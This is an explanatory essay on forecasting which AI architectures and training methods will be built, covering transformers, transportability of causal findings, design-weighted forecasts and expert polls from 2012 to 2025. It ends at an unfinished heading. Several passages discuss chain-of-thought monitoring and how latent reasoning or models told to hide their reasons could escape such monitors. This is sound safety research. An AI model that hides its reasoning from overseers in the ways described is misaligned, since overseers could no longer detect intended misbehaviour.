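# Forecasting which AI architectures and training methods will be built

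## Why conclusions about future AI depend on how it will be built

Forecasting AI design means predicting which architectures and training methods developers will use in future AI systems. It differs from forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability, because two equally capable systems can work in quite different ways. Recorded forecasts range from expert polls in 2012 to public bets still open in December 2026. These forecasts matter to safety researchers, who experiment on today's models and hope the results will hold for models that haven't been trained yet. Whether the results hold depends partly on how those later models work internally.

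### Architectures and training paradigms

An architecture is the fixed structure of a model's computation: its layers, what each layer calculates, and how information passes between them. Engineers choose the architecture before training, which then sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers within it. A training paradigm is the broad method by which a model learns its abilities, such as predicting text or earning reward for correct answers. Developers can train the same architecture under several paradigms, so a forecast of how AI will be built has to cover both architecture and training paradigm.

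Most leading general-purpose models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A transformer instead uses attention, which lets each token draw information from the other tokens. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values. During training, the network does this for all tokens at once, which suits chips built for parallel arithmetic. The larger of the 2017 models trained in three and a half days on eight such chips.

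Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which developers then refine for particular uses.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, and the training procedure adjusts it to do more of what earned reward. The reward can come from human ratings of the model's answers or from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning after pretraining, when the model already knows a good deal.

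A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out as text before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompting alone can produce one. Given eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, a large model reasoned in the same style and set a new best score on a collection of mathematical word problems. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that produce long chains of thought without examples.

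Monitoring these written chains is also the clearest example of a safety method that depends on how a model is designed. A human or automatic overseer can read the chains for signs of intended misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explained why this should work on hard tasks. As a transformer processes a token, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return from a late layer to an early one only through the text the model has just written. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through that text. The architecture doesn't make the text intelligible, so their argument also relies on pretraining, which gives models a strong tendency to use words the way people do.

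So the method depends on both the architecture and the training, and a change in either could make it stop working. Heavy reinforcement learning might make the text less like legible English. An architecture with latent reasoning would not need the text at all, because it carries reasoning in internal numbers over many steps without writing it out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for this kind of monitoring. One is that the written chain exists and is necessary, which might not hold if models move away from reasoning in text.

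A change of design can also make an old worry less pressing. *No, alignment isn't solved*, from the newsletter Transformer, recounts that it was once unclear how anyone would teach an AI system human values. That worry was reasonable for the kind of system people had in mind. But pretraining on huge quantities of human writing became the dominant method, and models picked up a fair understanding of those values from the text.

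### Carrying a finding from one population to another

Medicine and the social sciences have long had the same difficulty, since researchers run a trial in one place and want to act on the results in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a formal theory of when this is legitimate. They use "transport" to mean the transfer of a causal finding from the population in the experiment (the source) to a new population (the target).

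Their opening example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and where nobody has run a trial. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York. Let y be the outcome and z the age group, and let do(x) mean that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, as opposed to watching who happens to take it. The natural estimate is then

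P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The formula weights the effect found for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the results. In an invented example, the treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, compared with 40% in New York. The cure rate is 51% in Los Angeles, and the formula gives 42% for New York.

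Whether the estimate is right depends on what differs between the two cities. Pearl and Bareinboim record this in a selection diagram. An ordinary causal diagram shows variables as points, with arrows from causes to effects. A selection diagram adds square nodes, labelled S, that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the source and target populations. In the example, a single square points to age. Leaving a variable without a square assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations. Here the outcome has no square, so the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If every variable has a square, the populations may have no mechanism in common, and researchers can learn nothing about one from an experiment in the other.

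The formula holds under a condition that researchers can check using the diagram. They must have observed a set of characteristics Z that were fixed before the treatment, so the treatment can't affect them. Once they know Z and set the treatment X, the differences S between the populations must provide no further information about the outcome Y. Formally, Y is independent of S given Z and X in the diagram with all arrows into X deleted. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a Z "S-admissible".

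A researcher can easily pick a Z that fails. Suppose the study recorded language proficiency but not age, and proficiency is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If proficiency differs because the cities' age distributions differ, the unchanged result is wrong. The proficiency data would look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know why proficiency differs to choose the right formula.

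Matching AI models by benchmark score could repeat the mistake made with language proficiency. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of evidence that developers increasingly tune the training data of newer models to resemble benchmark tasks. An old and a new model with equal scores may therefore differ in the underlying ability, and a researcher who matches them by score could be wrong to expect the same effect in both.

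Several groups have begun to treat findings about AI in these terms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the idea to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, where a component that seems to control a behaviour on one set of inputs often doesn't control it on another. König and colleagues apply it to variation in the "training recipe", which is everything developers control, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. In their framework, external validity concerns how much an effect differs from one recipe to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading a single study as information about one configuration.

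The theory covers some changes in AI quite well. Suppose a monitor catches most faults on easy tasks and fewer on hard ones, and later models will do more hard tasks. If only the difficulty changes, the formula gives the new catch rate by reweighting the old rates to match the new mix of tasks. A new architecture is harder to handle because it may change how the outcome itself is produced, so that a fault of given difficulty may no longer be as easy to catch. It may even break the assumption that source and target share one causal diagram and differ only in the mechanisms inside it. Latent reasoning gives information a path that a text-reasoning transformer lacks, which seems closer to adding an arrow to the diagram than to altering a mechanism. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their method can accommodate some structural differences, but they leave the harder ones aside.

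### When the target does not exist yet

The transport formula needs P*(z), the age distribution of the target population, which can be measured for New York because the city already exists. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, point out that the classical theory cannot produce a value without data from the target, even for an effect it classifies as transportable. They instead compute an interval that holds for every target within a stated distance of the source. This method requires a limit on how far the mechanisms may shift and still assumes that the source and target share a causal diagram, so it suits an unsampled region better than an AI system whose basic design is still undecided.

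What one can do for such a system is list the designs it might have and give each a probability. Call a design d and its probability π(d). The probabilities together form the design distribution. If P_d(y|do(x)) is the effect in systems of design d, the forecast for the future system is

Σ_d π(d) P_d(y|do(x))

which is an average over designs. Each P_d can come from experiments on existing models of that design, from the transport formula where its condition holds, or, failing both, from judgement.

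In a hypothetical example, a monitoring method catches 90% of faults in models that reason in text and 50% in models with latent reasoning. Future AI may also use some other design, for which the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Two forecasters who accept the same experimental results can therefore expect very different catch rates for future AI if they assign different probabilities to these designs.

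| | Text reasoning | Latent reasoning | Unlisted designs | Forecast catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% | 0% to 100% | |
| Weights, forecaster A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 73% to 83% |
| Weights, forecaster B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 52% to 72% |

For forecaster A, the listed designs contribute 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 73 points and the unlisted ones add 0 to 10, for a total between 73 and 83. For forecaster B, the listed designs contribute 27 + 25 = 52 points and the unlisted ones add 0 to 20, for a total between 52 and 72. The ranges do not overlap. A might accept the method as a main safeguard, while B could consider it little better than a coin toss, and no further test on today's text-reasoning models would make their estimates agree.

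Neither set of weights is far-fetched. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looped transformers, which can do some of their reasoning internally, in its model GPT-6 Astra. The 50% is only a number chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found in its experiments that latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the result depended on the task and the monitor.

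A system's catch rate will be about 90% if it reasons in text and about 50% if it does not. The 73% figure is a forecaster's average of these two cases, not a rate any actual system will have, so someone who must plan for the bad case should look at the separate figures. The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that using the method does not affect which design developers choose. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider monitorability when deciding whether to go ahead with a new architecture. If developers follow this advice, a good monitor makes the designs it works on more likely to be built.

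A finding that holds across all plausible designs doesn't depend on a forecast of which design will be built. If the catch rate were 70% in every design, for example, the weights would drop out of the sum and A and B would agree on 70%. This independence is a good reason to look for such findings, or to repeat an experiment on several architectures before relying on its result. A test of outward behaviour will run on almost any system that takes instructions and acts on them, but the score may still change with the design.

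Forecasters are most tempted to leave out the weight on unlisted designs, because they have nothing definite to say about them. If A and B drop this weight and rescale the other two to sum to one, their forecasts become single figures, 81% for A and 65% for B. These look more precise, but only because they rest on the unstated assumption that any surprise will behave like the mixture of designs already listed. The history of the transformer counts against that assumption. Before 2017, recurrent networks were the established state of the art for text, and a careful list from 2016 would have put them at the top. Attention was already known, but it was nearly always used as an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and discarded the recurrent network, and a forecaster could have known every component and still not had that design on the list. Some people go further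 and argue that nobody can predict a change of paradigm. Even if they are right, forecasters can still check how often past lists left out the winning design, and use that to set the weight on unlisted designs.

Forecasters also have to judge how finely to divide the list of designs. Every training recipe is technically a separate design, but no forecaster can assign probabilities to millions of them. It makes sense to group recipes when the finding is the same for all of them. A finding about a monitor that reads chains of thought depends on whether the model reasons in text, so forecasters can ignore many other differences between models. A method that reads a model's internal numbers would need a different division.

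Even a correct forecast of a model's design would not be enough to predict what the model will learn. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Within one family of looped models, when the researchers told the model to hide its reasons, extra loops made some tasks harder to monitor but had little effect on others. Training data also matter. König and colleagues cite several reports that scaling laws, which developers use to predict a large model's performance from that of small ones, hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same.

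Later stages of training can also undo the effects of earlier ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about AIs that take misaligned actions. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. A prediction based on measurements taken before reasoning training could therefore still have been wrong about the finished model, even with perfect knowledge of its architecture.

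The P_d are also hard to estimate. Newer architectures arrive together with newer data, so comparing old and new models mixes the effects of the two, and König and colleagues warn against attributing any improvement to the architecture alone. The P_d therefore deserve about as much suspicion as the weights.

### Judging past forecasts

The record of earlier forecasts is an obvious guide for setting the weights. For each forecast, we need to know what the forecaster predicted and how confidently, what the forecaster could have known at the time, and what developers then built.

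Many predictions about AI are too vague to be proven wrong. "Neural networks will matter" fits almost any outcome, but "a transformer will hold the top score on this benchmark on this date" can be checked. The better bets include resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the prediction came true. The forecaster's confidence also matters, because one outcome is weak evidence about a cautious forecast. Giving the winning design a 1% probability was probably a serious mistake, but giving it 20% was not. It can also be hard to establish what developers built when companies keep their architectures secret, or to decide who was right when they combine an old design with a new one and both sides can claim to have won.

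Hindsight distorts the question of what could have been known more than it distorts the other questions. Once a design has succeeded, the early papers that pointed towards it are easy to find, while equally promising papers that led nowhere are forgotten. A fair judgement requires comparing the evidence available at the time for that design with the evidence for its rivals, and asking whether a well-informed person had grounds to prefer the design that succeeded.

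## Expert polls on the route to machine intelligence, 2012 to 2025

Polls of AI researchers usually ask when machines will reach some level of ability, and a few also ask how. In 2012 and 2013, shortly before language models changed the field, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a poll that asked both questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes four groups that they invited by email.

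| Group | Who they were | Asked in | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 |
| AGI | Participants of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks | December 2012 | 72 of 111 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek association of AI researchers | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 |

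In total, the 549 people surveyed sent 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. PT-AI participants mostly did no technical work and often doubted claims of easy progress. AGI participants, who supplied 42% of the replies, thought the field should return to building general intelligence. A few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once in each.

### What the experts ticked

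Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that performs at least as well as an ordinary person in most professions. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it and let respondents tick any number of 17 options. Respondents saw only the names in the first column below.

| Option | Meaning | Ticked by |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | The study of how minds work | 47.9% |
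| Integrated cognitive architectures | Systems that combine memory, planning and other faculties | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | Methods taken from how brains compute | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | Connected simple units whose links are adjusted in training | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | More calculation in the same time | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | More examples to learn from | 35.5% |
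| Embodied systems | AI that acts in the world through a body | 34.9% |
| Other methods, completely unknown | Ideas nobody has had yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | A working digital copy of a particular brain | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | Programs improved by variation and selection | 29.0% |
| Other methods, known to at least one investigator | Existing ideas missing from the list | 23.7% |
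| Logic-based systems | Explicit rules and formal inference | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | The mathematics of the shortest programs that produce given data | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | Many simple agents acting together | 13.6% |
| Robotics | | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | Networks of variables linked by probabilities | 2.6% |

Müller and Bostrom put this question first partly so that people would think about what such a machine involves before guessing its date. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a certain approach expected the machine earlier or later, but found no relevant correlation. They described the list as an eclectic mix whose particular options were "not of much significance", so it would be unfair to treat the answers as the experts' considered view of AI design.

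Some respondents seem to have read the options loosely. About 30 chose the option that no method would ever contribute, which should mean that machine intelligence never arrives. Yet only two people answered "never" when Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which it had a 10% chance of existing. A few of the 30 may have skipped that question, but it's unlikely that 28 did.

Whole brain emulation was the only option on which Müller and Bostrom found a significant difference between the groups. Nobody in the TOP100 group ticked it, while 46% of the AGI group did. The AGI group accounted for roughly 33 of the option's 49 ticks, and without that group its share would have been about 16% instead of 29%, so the overall figure depends heavily on who was invited and who answered. The survey could easily have missed other differences because the groups were so small. If 40% of all highly cited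 authors favoured an option, the share in a random sample of 29 could well be anywhere from 22% to 58%.

People who rejected the whole subject were probably missing too. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, declined, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then personally emailed 28 non-respondents to urge them to reply, and three did. They compared only the predicted dates in those replies, so the comparison doesn't test the answers about approaches.

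### What the poll got right and wrong

Today's leading general-purpose models are neural networks trained on very large datasets with very fast chips. More than a third of respondents chose each of networks, hardware and data, so the experts did not overlook them. Logic-based systems ranked well down the list, which also looks right. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, neural networks vastly outpaced such systems in the early 2010s, about the time of the poll.

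The three most popular options were less successful. All of them involve learning how minds or brains work and applying that knowledge, and developers of language models have needed rather little of it. The expectation goes back at least to 2006, when the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 who answered, 40% said in more than 50 years and 14% said never. Anyone who expected thinking machines to arrive without that understanding could not say so in their answer.

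The 2012 question had a similar gap, because it listed ingredients separately and gave respondents no way to record the combination that mattered most, one large network trained on a large dataset. The published shares are not enough to work out how many people ticked networks, hardware and data together. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%, and would be about 5% (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355), or nine people, if the three choices were unrelated. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous raw data online, so anyone could count the real number. But that count would include people who expected three separate contributions, because they would have ticked the same boxes as people who foresaw the combination.

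The list also included few training methods. It offered evolutionary algorithms but not reinforcement learning or learning by predicting text, the two methods that developers of language models came to rely on. The other options ranged from a broad family of architectures (neural networks) to academic disciplines, resources and an industry (robotics), so even a respondent who foresaw the design of later systems could have indicated only part of it.

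The 32.5% of respondents who chose completely unknown methods are an early example of experts allowing for designs that nobody had thought of, but the figure doesn't show how likely they thought such designs were. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, could reasonably count for either this option or neural networks, because it was both a new architecture and a neural network.

### Why ticked boxes are not probabilities

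The shares in the table add up to 473.5%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. Ticking several is reasonable because several approaches can contribute to the same machine, but it means the shares are not a design distribution, whose probabilities would add up to 100%.

Dividing each share by the total doesn't help, because the result depends on how Müller and Bostrom split the list into options. Neural networks would come out at 8.4%, but if the list had offered separate boxes for networks that handle images and networks that handle language, the two together would probably have drawn more ticks, even if people's beliefs were the same.

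A more serious problem is that a tick doesn't show how confident an expert is. Suppose 100 experts all think there's a 40% chance that neural networks will be the main route. Neural networks will score 100% in the poll if the experts tick every route they consider more than 30% likely, but zero if they tick only routes they consider more likely than not.

Scoring rules require a stated probability, which a tick doesn't give. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If neural networks turn out to be the main route, 100 experts who all gave them a 40% chance would each score (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If instead 40 of the experts were certain of neural networks and 60 were certain of something else, the average forecast would still be 40%,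 but the 40 would score 0 and the 60 would score 1, for an average of 0.60. The 39.6% of ticks for neural networks is compatible with either the cautious first group or the mostly overconfident second group.

The poll's answers can't be scored for accuracy because "might contribute the most" has no resolution criteria. A defender of cognitive science, for example, could argue that neural networks began as a crude model of brain cells. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perception, not obtain well-founded predictions. The poll is a useful record of what researchers found promising in 2012, but it can't show whether they gave the winning design a 1% chance or a 20% chance, which would be the most useful thing to know when judging them.

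### Two detailed forecasts from the same years

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names five possible routes to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. They are artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations of people. Bostrom thought that having several possible routes made it more likely that one of them would lead to superintelligence.

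He divided the first route into three approaches in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article published in The Conversation the same year. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain without copying its details, or work from mathematics with little help from biology. They might also rely on brute computing force, for example with genetic algorithms, and let hardware partly substitute for insight. He preferred the mathematical approach because it would force the builders to understand what they were making, whereas the other two could succeed without full understanding.

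Bostrom wrote that nobody knew which path would reach machine intelligence first, and he gave no probabilities, so there is again no forecast to score. His description of brute force still fits language models in an important respect, because their developers used a great deal of hardware and did not fully understand the result. He had the wrong technique in mind, but he identified a property of the coming systems that matters more to a safety researcher than the technique does. Such properties may be easier to forecast correctly than a named architecture.

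Bostrom could describe whole brain emulation more concretely than any other route. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would extract the map of connections from the images, researchers would add a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer would run the resulting simulation. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no theoretical breakthrough. He also expected partial success to help people build brain-inspired AI before anyone completed an emulation.

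The economist Robin Hanson committed more firmly to this route. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated workers in detail and assumes that emulations will arrive before other machines of human ability, within the next century or so. He argued that emulation needs good enough scans, good enough models of brain cells and cheap enough computers, and that all three were improving. For ordinary AI, he relied on an informal poll in which he asked experienced researchers how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

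No laboratory has emulated a human brain, and AI based on other methods has moved far faster than Hanson's rate. Emulation was appealing because nobody would have to understand intelligence to reproduce it. That reasoning was good, but it applied equally to large networks that learn from data, because training finds the mechanisms that engineers don't know how to write. Hanson compared emulation with the AI research of previous decades, whose rate of progress is a poor guide once researchers change methods.

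### Language researchers on scaling, 2022

Ten years after Müller and Bostrom's survey, the question had become much narrower. Researchers were arguing about whether it would be enough to scale up large language models by training bigger versions on more data with more computing power. In May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field of getting computers to handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

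Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two publications in the field's main venues since 2019. Michael and colleagues report results for these 327, who were about 5% of all researchers meeting that criterion. Among them, 73% were academics, 58% were based in the United States, and 37% had found the survey through Twitter.

Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques", given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, with no neutral option. Only 17% agreed, but on average respondents predicted that 47% of their peers would. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

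By contrast, respondents underestimated support for three views that favored older ideas, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Half agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions that experts build into a model. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science.

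Anyone who judged expert opinion in 2022 from talk at conferences or on social media would therefore have been badly wrong. Experts' predictions of what their colleagues think cannot replace a poll, and the respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

It's harder to say whether the 17% or the 83% were right. The statement covers every important problem and allows for a century's growth in resources, so nothing that happens soon can prove it true, and a sceptic can always name a problem that remains. It's also unclear how much an established technique can change before it counts as a new one. Developers have since added long reinforcement learning runs to pretrained models, which could be called either scaling or a new method. The view that linguistic structure is necessary looks weaker now that language models handle so much of the field's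 work without it, but that view is also hard to disprove, because it only claims that structure is needed for "some important problem".

The statement about 2030 is a better forecast because it has a date and a measure, though someone will still have to decide what counts as "clear inspiration". The 61% surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought that even the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old.

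They also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, at 33%, was new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, though respondents had expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular. Each person had to choose one source, so the shares add up to 100%, unlike those from 2012, but they are still shares of respondents rather than probability estimates.

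### The AAAI poll of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled its community for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result: 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Fortune (2025) compared this with the expectations of company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could arrive as early as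 2026.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because Amodei's statement is about a date and the AAAI question is about a method. A researcher who thought that one more new idea was needed, and would come soon, could expect AGI within two years and still be among the 76%. The question also covers all current approaches, though people often repeat the result as a verdict on language models alone. It gives no date, and it leaves respondents to decide which changes count as more than scaling. By early 2025 some developers were already training language models to reason with reinforcement learning, and respondents who counted that as a current approach interpreted the question differently from those who counted it as something new.

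AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, human-level reasoning would require. Of the respondents, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. This comes closer to a design forecast than anything else in the three polls, but there is no unit for measuring the percentage. Scientific American describes an existing method in which a language model translates a problem into Python code, a computer runs the code, and the model puts the answer into words. That system is largely symbolic if the percentage measures which part does the calculation, but almost entirely a neural network if it measures what had to be trained.

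Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning. If all of them answered this question, the 61.8% represents only about 160 people, who presumably had more interest in reasoning research than the rest. The same self-selection affects the result on robots and other embodied AI. Three quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 31% of the sample had picked the topic. AAAI warns of this bias.

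### Who answers and who builds

In all three polls, many respondents favoured ingredients from the study of minds, language or logic, but developers have mostly made more progress by other means. The samples and questions differ too much to establish a trend. Researchers may have been right but early, in which case today's methods will stall without these ingredients. Or they may have named what they hoped would matter. Michael and colleagues suggest wishful thinking as one reason why 82% of their respondents wanted more use of other sciences while so little work of that kind was being done.

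A third explanation is that the 2022 and 2025 samples were mostly academic, while companies choose the designs of the largest models, under pressure from cost and competitors. A poll of academics can therefore measure their beliefs accurately and still be a poor guide to what companies are about to build. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited research of the next ten years. In the same survey, 85% of academics but only 68% of industry respondents wanted to draw more on other sciences.

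O'Donovan and colleagues object to prediction polls in general, arguing that they treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. Their own survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers asked about opinions and worries instead. Their objection is fair when a newspaper reports a single median or majority, but weaker when each person gives a probability and the pollsters publish the whole spread, because readers can then see the uncertainty and disagreement.

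None of the three polls collected probabilities for AI designs. A poll could do this by having each respondent estimate the probability that the top model on a named benchmark in a given year will still use attention, with rules for cases where the developer keeps the architecture secret. Prediction markets and public bets on AI design have since used roughly similar questions.

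## Pretrained language models, a route few expected

The projects AI laboratories chose show what their researchers thought was worth working on, beyond what they said in polls. From 2015 to 2019, leading laboratories put a great deal of work into agents, which are systems that act in an environment to achieve a goal, and trained them by reinforcement learning in games and simulations. But the first AI systems that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a written request came from language models pretrained on text.

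### Agents in games and simulations

In June 2016, half a year after its founding, OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It planned to build a household robot, a single agent that could play a wide variety of games, and an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in language. But OpenAI saw no promising algorithm for holding a conversation or following complex instructions, and expected both to need "new learning algorithms and paradigms".

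That December the company released Universe, a platform for training agents on existing software. An agent received the pixels of a screen as input and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse (OpenAI, *Universe*, 2016). For many games, a small neural network read the score from the screen, which served as the reward. The first release had a thousand environments, including browser games and web tasks, and OpenAI was working on harder tasks such as booking a flight.

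OpenAI wanted to fix a weakness in its agents, which started every new task from nothing and needed tens of millions of trials to learn it. It argued that an agent with experience of many tasks could build up knowledge and reuse it. That diagnosis holds up well. Developers did find a way to give a model broad experience before it attempts a task, but the experience came from human writing, not a thousand games. There was already a hint of this in Universe, where agents failed to learn some web tasks by trial and error but could learn them by copying recordings of people.

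On the day of Universe's release, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI (Clark, 2016) that the new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Other companies were working on environments too. Facebook had released software for training agents on the game StarCraft, DeepMind was working with the publisher of StarCraft II, and Microsoft had adapted Minecraft. MIT Technology Review reported that DeepMind announced a platform for agents in three-dimensional worlds on the same day as Universe. Clark was right about computation but wrong about datasets, since language models learn from a very large static one.

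OpenAI's work on games produced a system that was superhuman at one video game, Dota. John Schulman, who co-led OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, described it in an August 2019 podcast, *Manifold Episode #16* (Hsu, 2019). Dota is played between teams of five, and OpenAI used one neural network to control all five heroes on a team. The network began with random actions and learned by playing against itself until it beat the world champions in a live match. OpenAI then let anyone play against it online, and some skilled players found weaknesses. Schulman said the system couldn't adapt after losing to a new trick because it needed thousands of hours of play or more to learn anything. This was the weakness that Universe was meant to fix.

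DeepMind's founders had a principled reason to look beyond text. The company's original business plan listed the idea that language is intelligence expressed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses" (quoted in a UX Magazine excerpt from *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's 2026 history of the company). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, thought a machine had to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to connect words with things. He reasoned that someone who had read all of Wikipedia but never picked anything up would not know what a glass weighs.

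### LeCun's cake

In the same week that OpenAI released Universe, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, gave a different account of how machines would learn. In a talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, he compared intelligence to a cake in which the bulk is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning, and the cherry is reinforcement learning (Synced, 2019). In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, while in unsupervised learning it finds patterns in unlabelled data, for example by predicting a hidden part of the data from the rest.

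In his January slides *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated how much information a machine has to predict under each training method. A reward occasionally supplies a few bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A human label supplies 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the missing parts of raw data supplies millions of bits, although they are less reliable. A large network has many weights to set, so LeCun concluded that most of its learning would have to come from prediction.

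This is close to how developers came to train language models, with a long stage of prediction followed by human examples and rewards. But LeCun treated text as just one kind of data among several. The abstract of his NIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, lists "images, videos and text" as raw data to learn from. The main example in the slides is predicting the next frames of a video, and filling in missing text is one item in a long list.

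The choice of data turned out to matter a lot. LeCun explained that video has many plausible futures, and that a network trained only to reduce its error will predict their average, which is a blur. He called generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones, "extremely promising" for this problem. He also conceded that video prediction was far from solved. Text largely avoids the problem. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, often some tens of thousands of tokens, so it can give each possible next token its own probability instead of averaging them. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Someone who accepted the cake argument in 2016 could have asked which kind of data was easiest to predict, and might have arrived at text.

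By October 2019, some months after GPT-2, LeCun had renamed the main part of the cake "self-supervised learning", but his slides still used future video frames as the example (LeCun, 2019). He believed that machines would get common sense by observing the world, and his research still follows that belief.

He therefore forecast the training paradigm fairly well but left open what data it would use. That gap would have been serious for a safety researcher, because a system that learned by predicting video would have given an overseer no obvious chain of thought to read. LeCun's safety proposal in the 2017 slides assumed an agent that minimises an objective function with two parts, a fixed safeguard and a trainable part that estimates what its human trainers value. The plan was reasonable for that agent, but it offers little help with questions specific to language models, such as whether their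 written reasoning can be trusted.

### Early results with text

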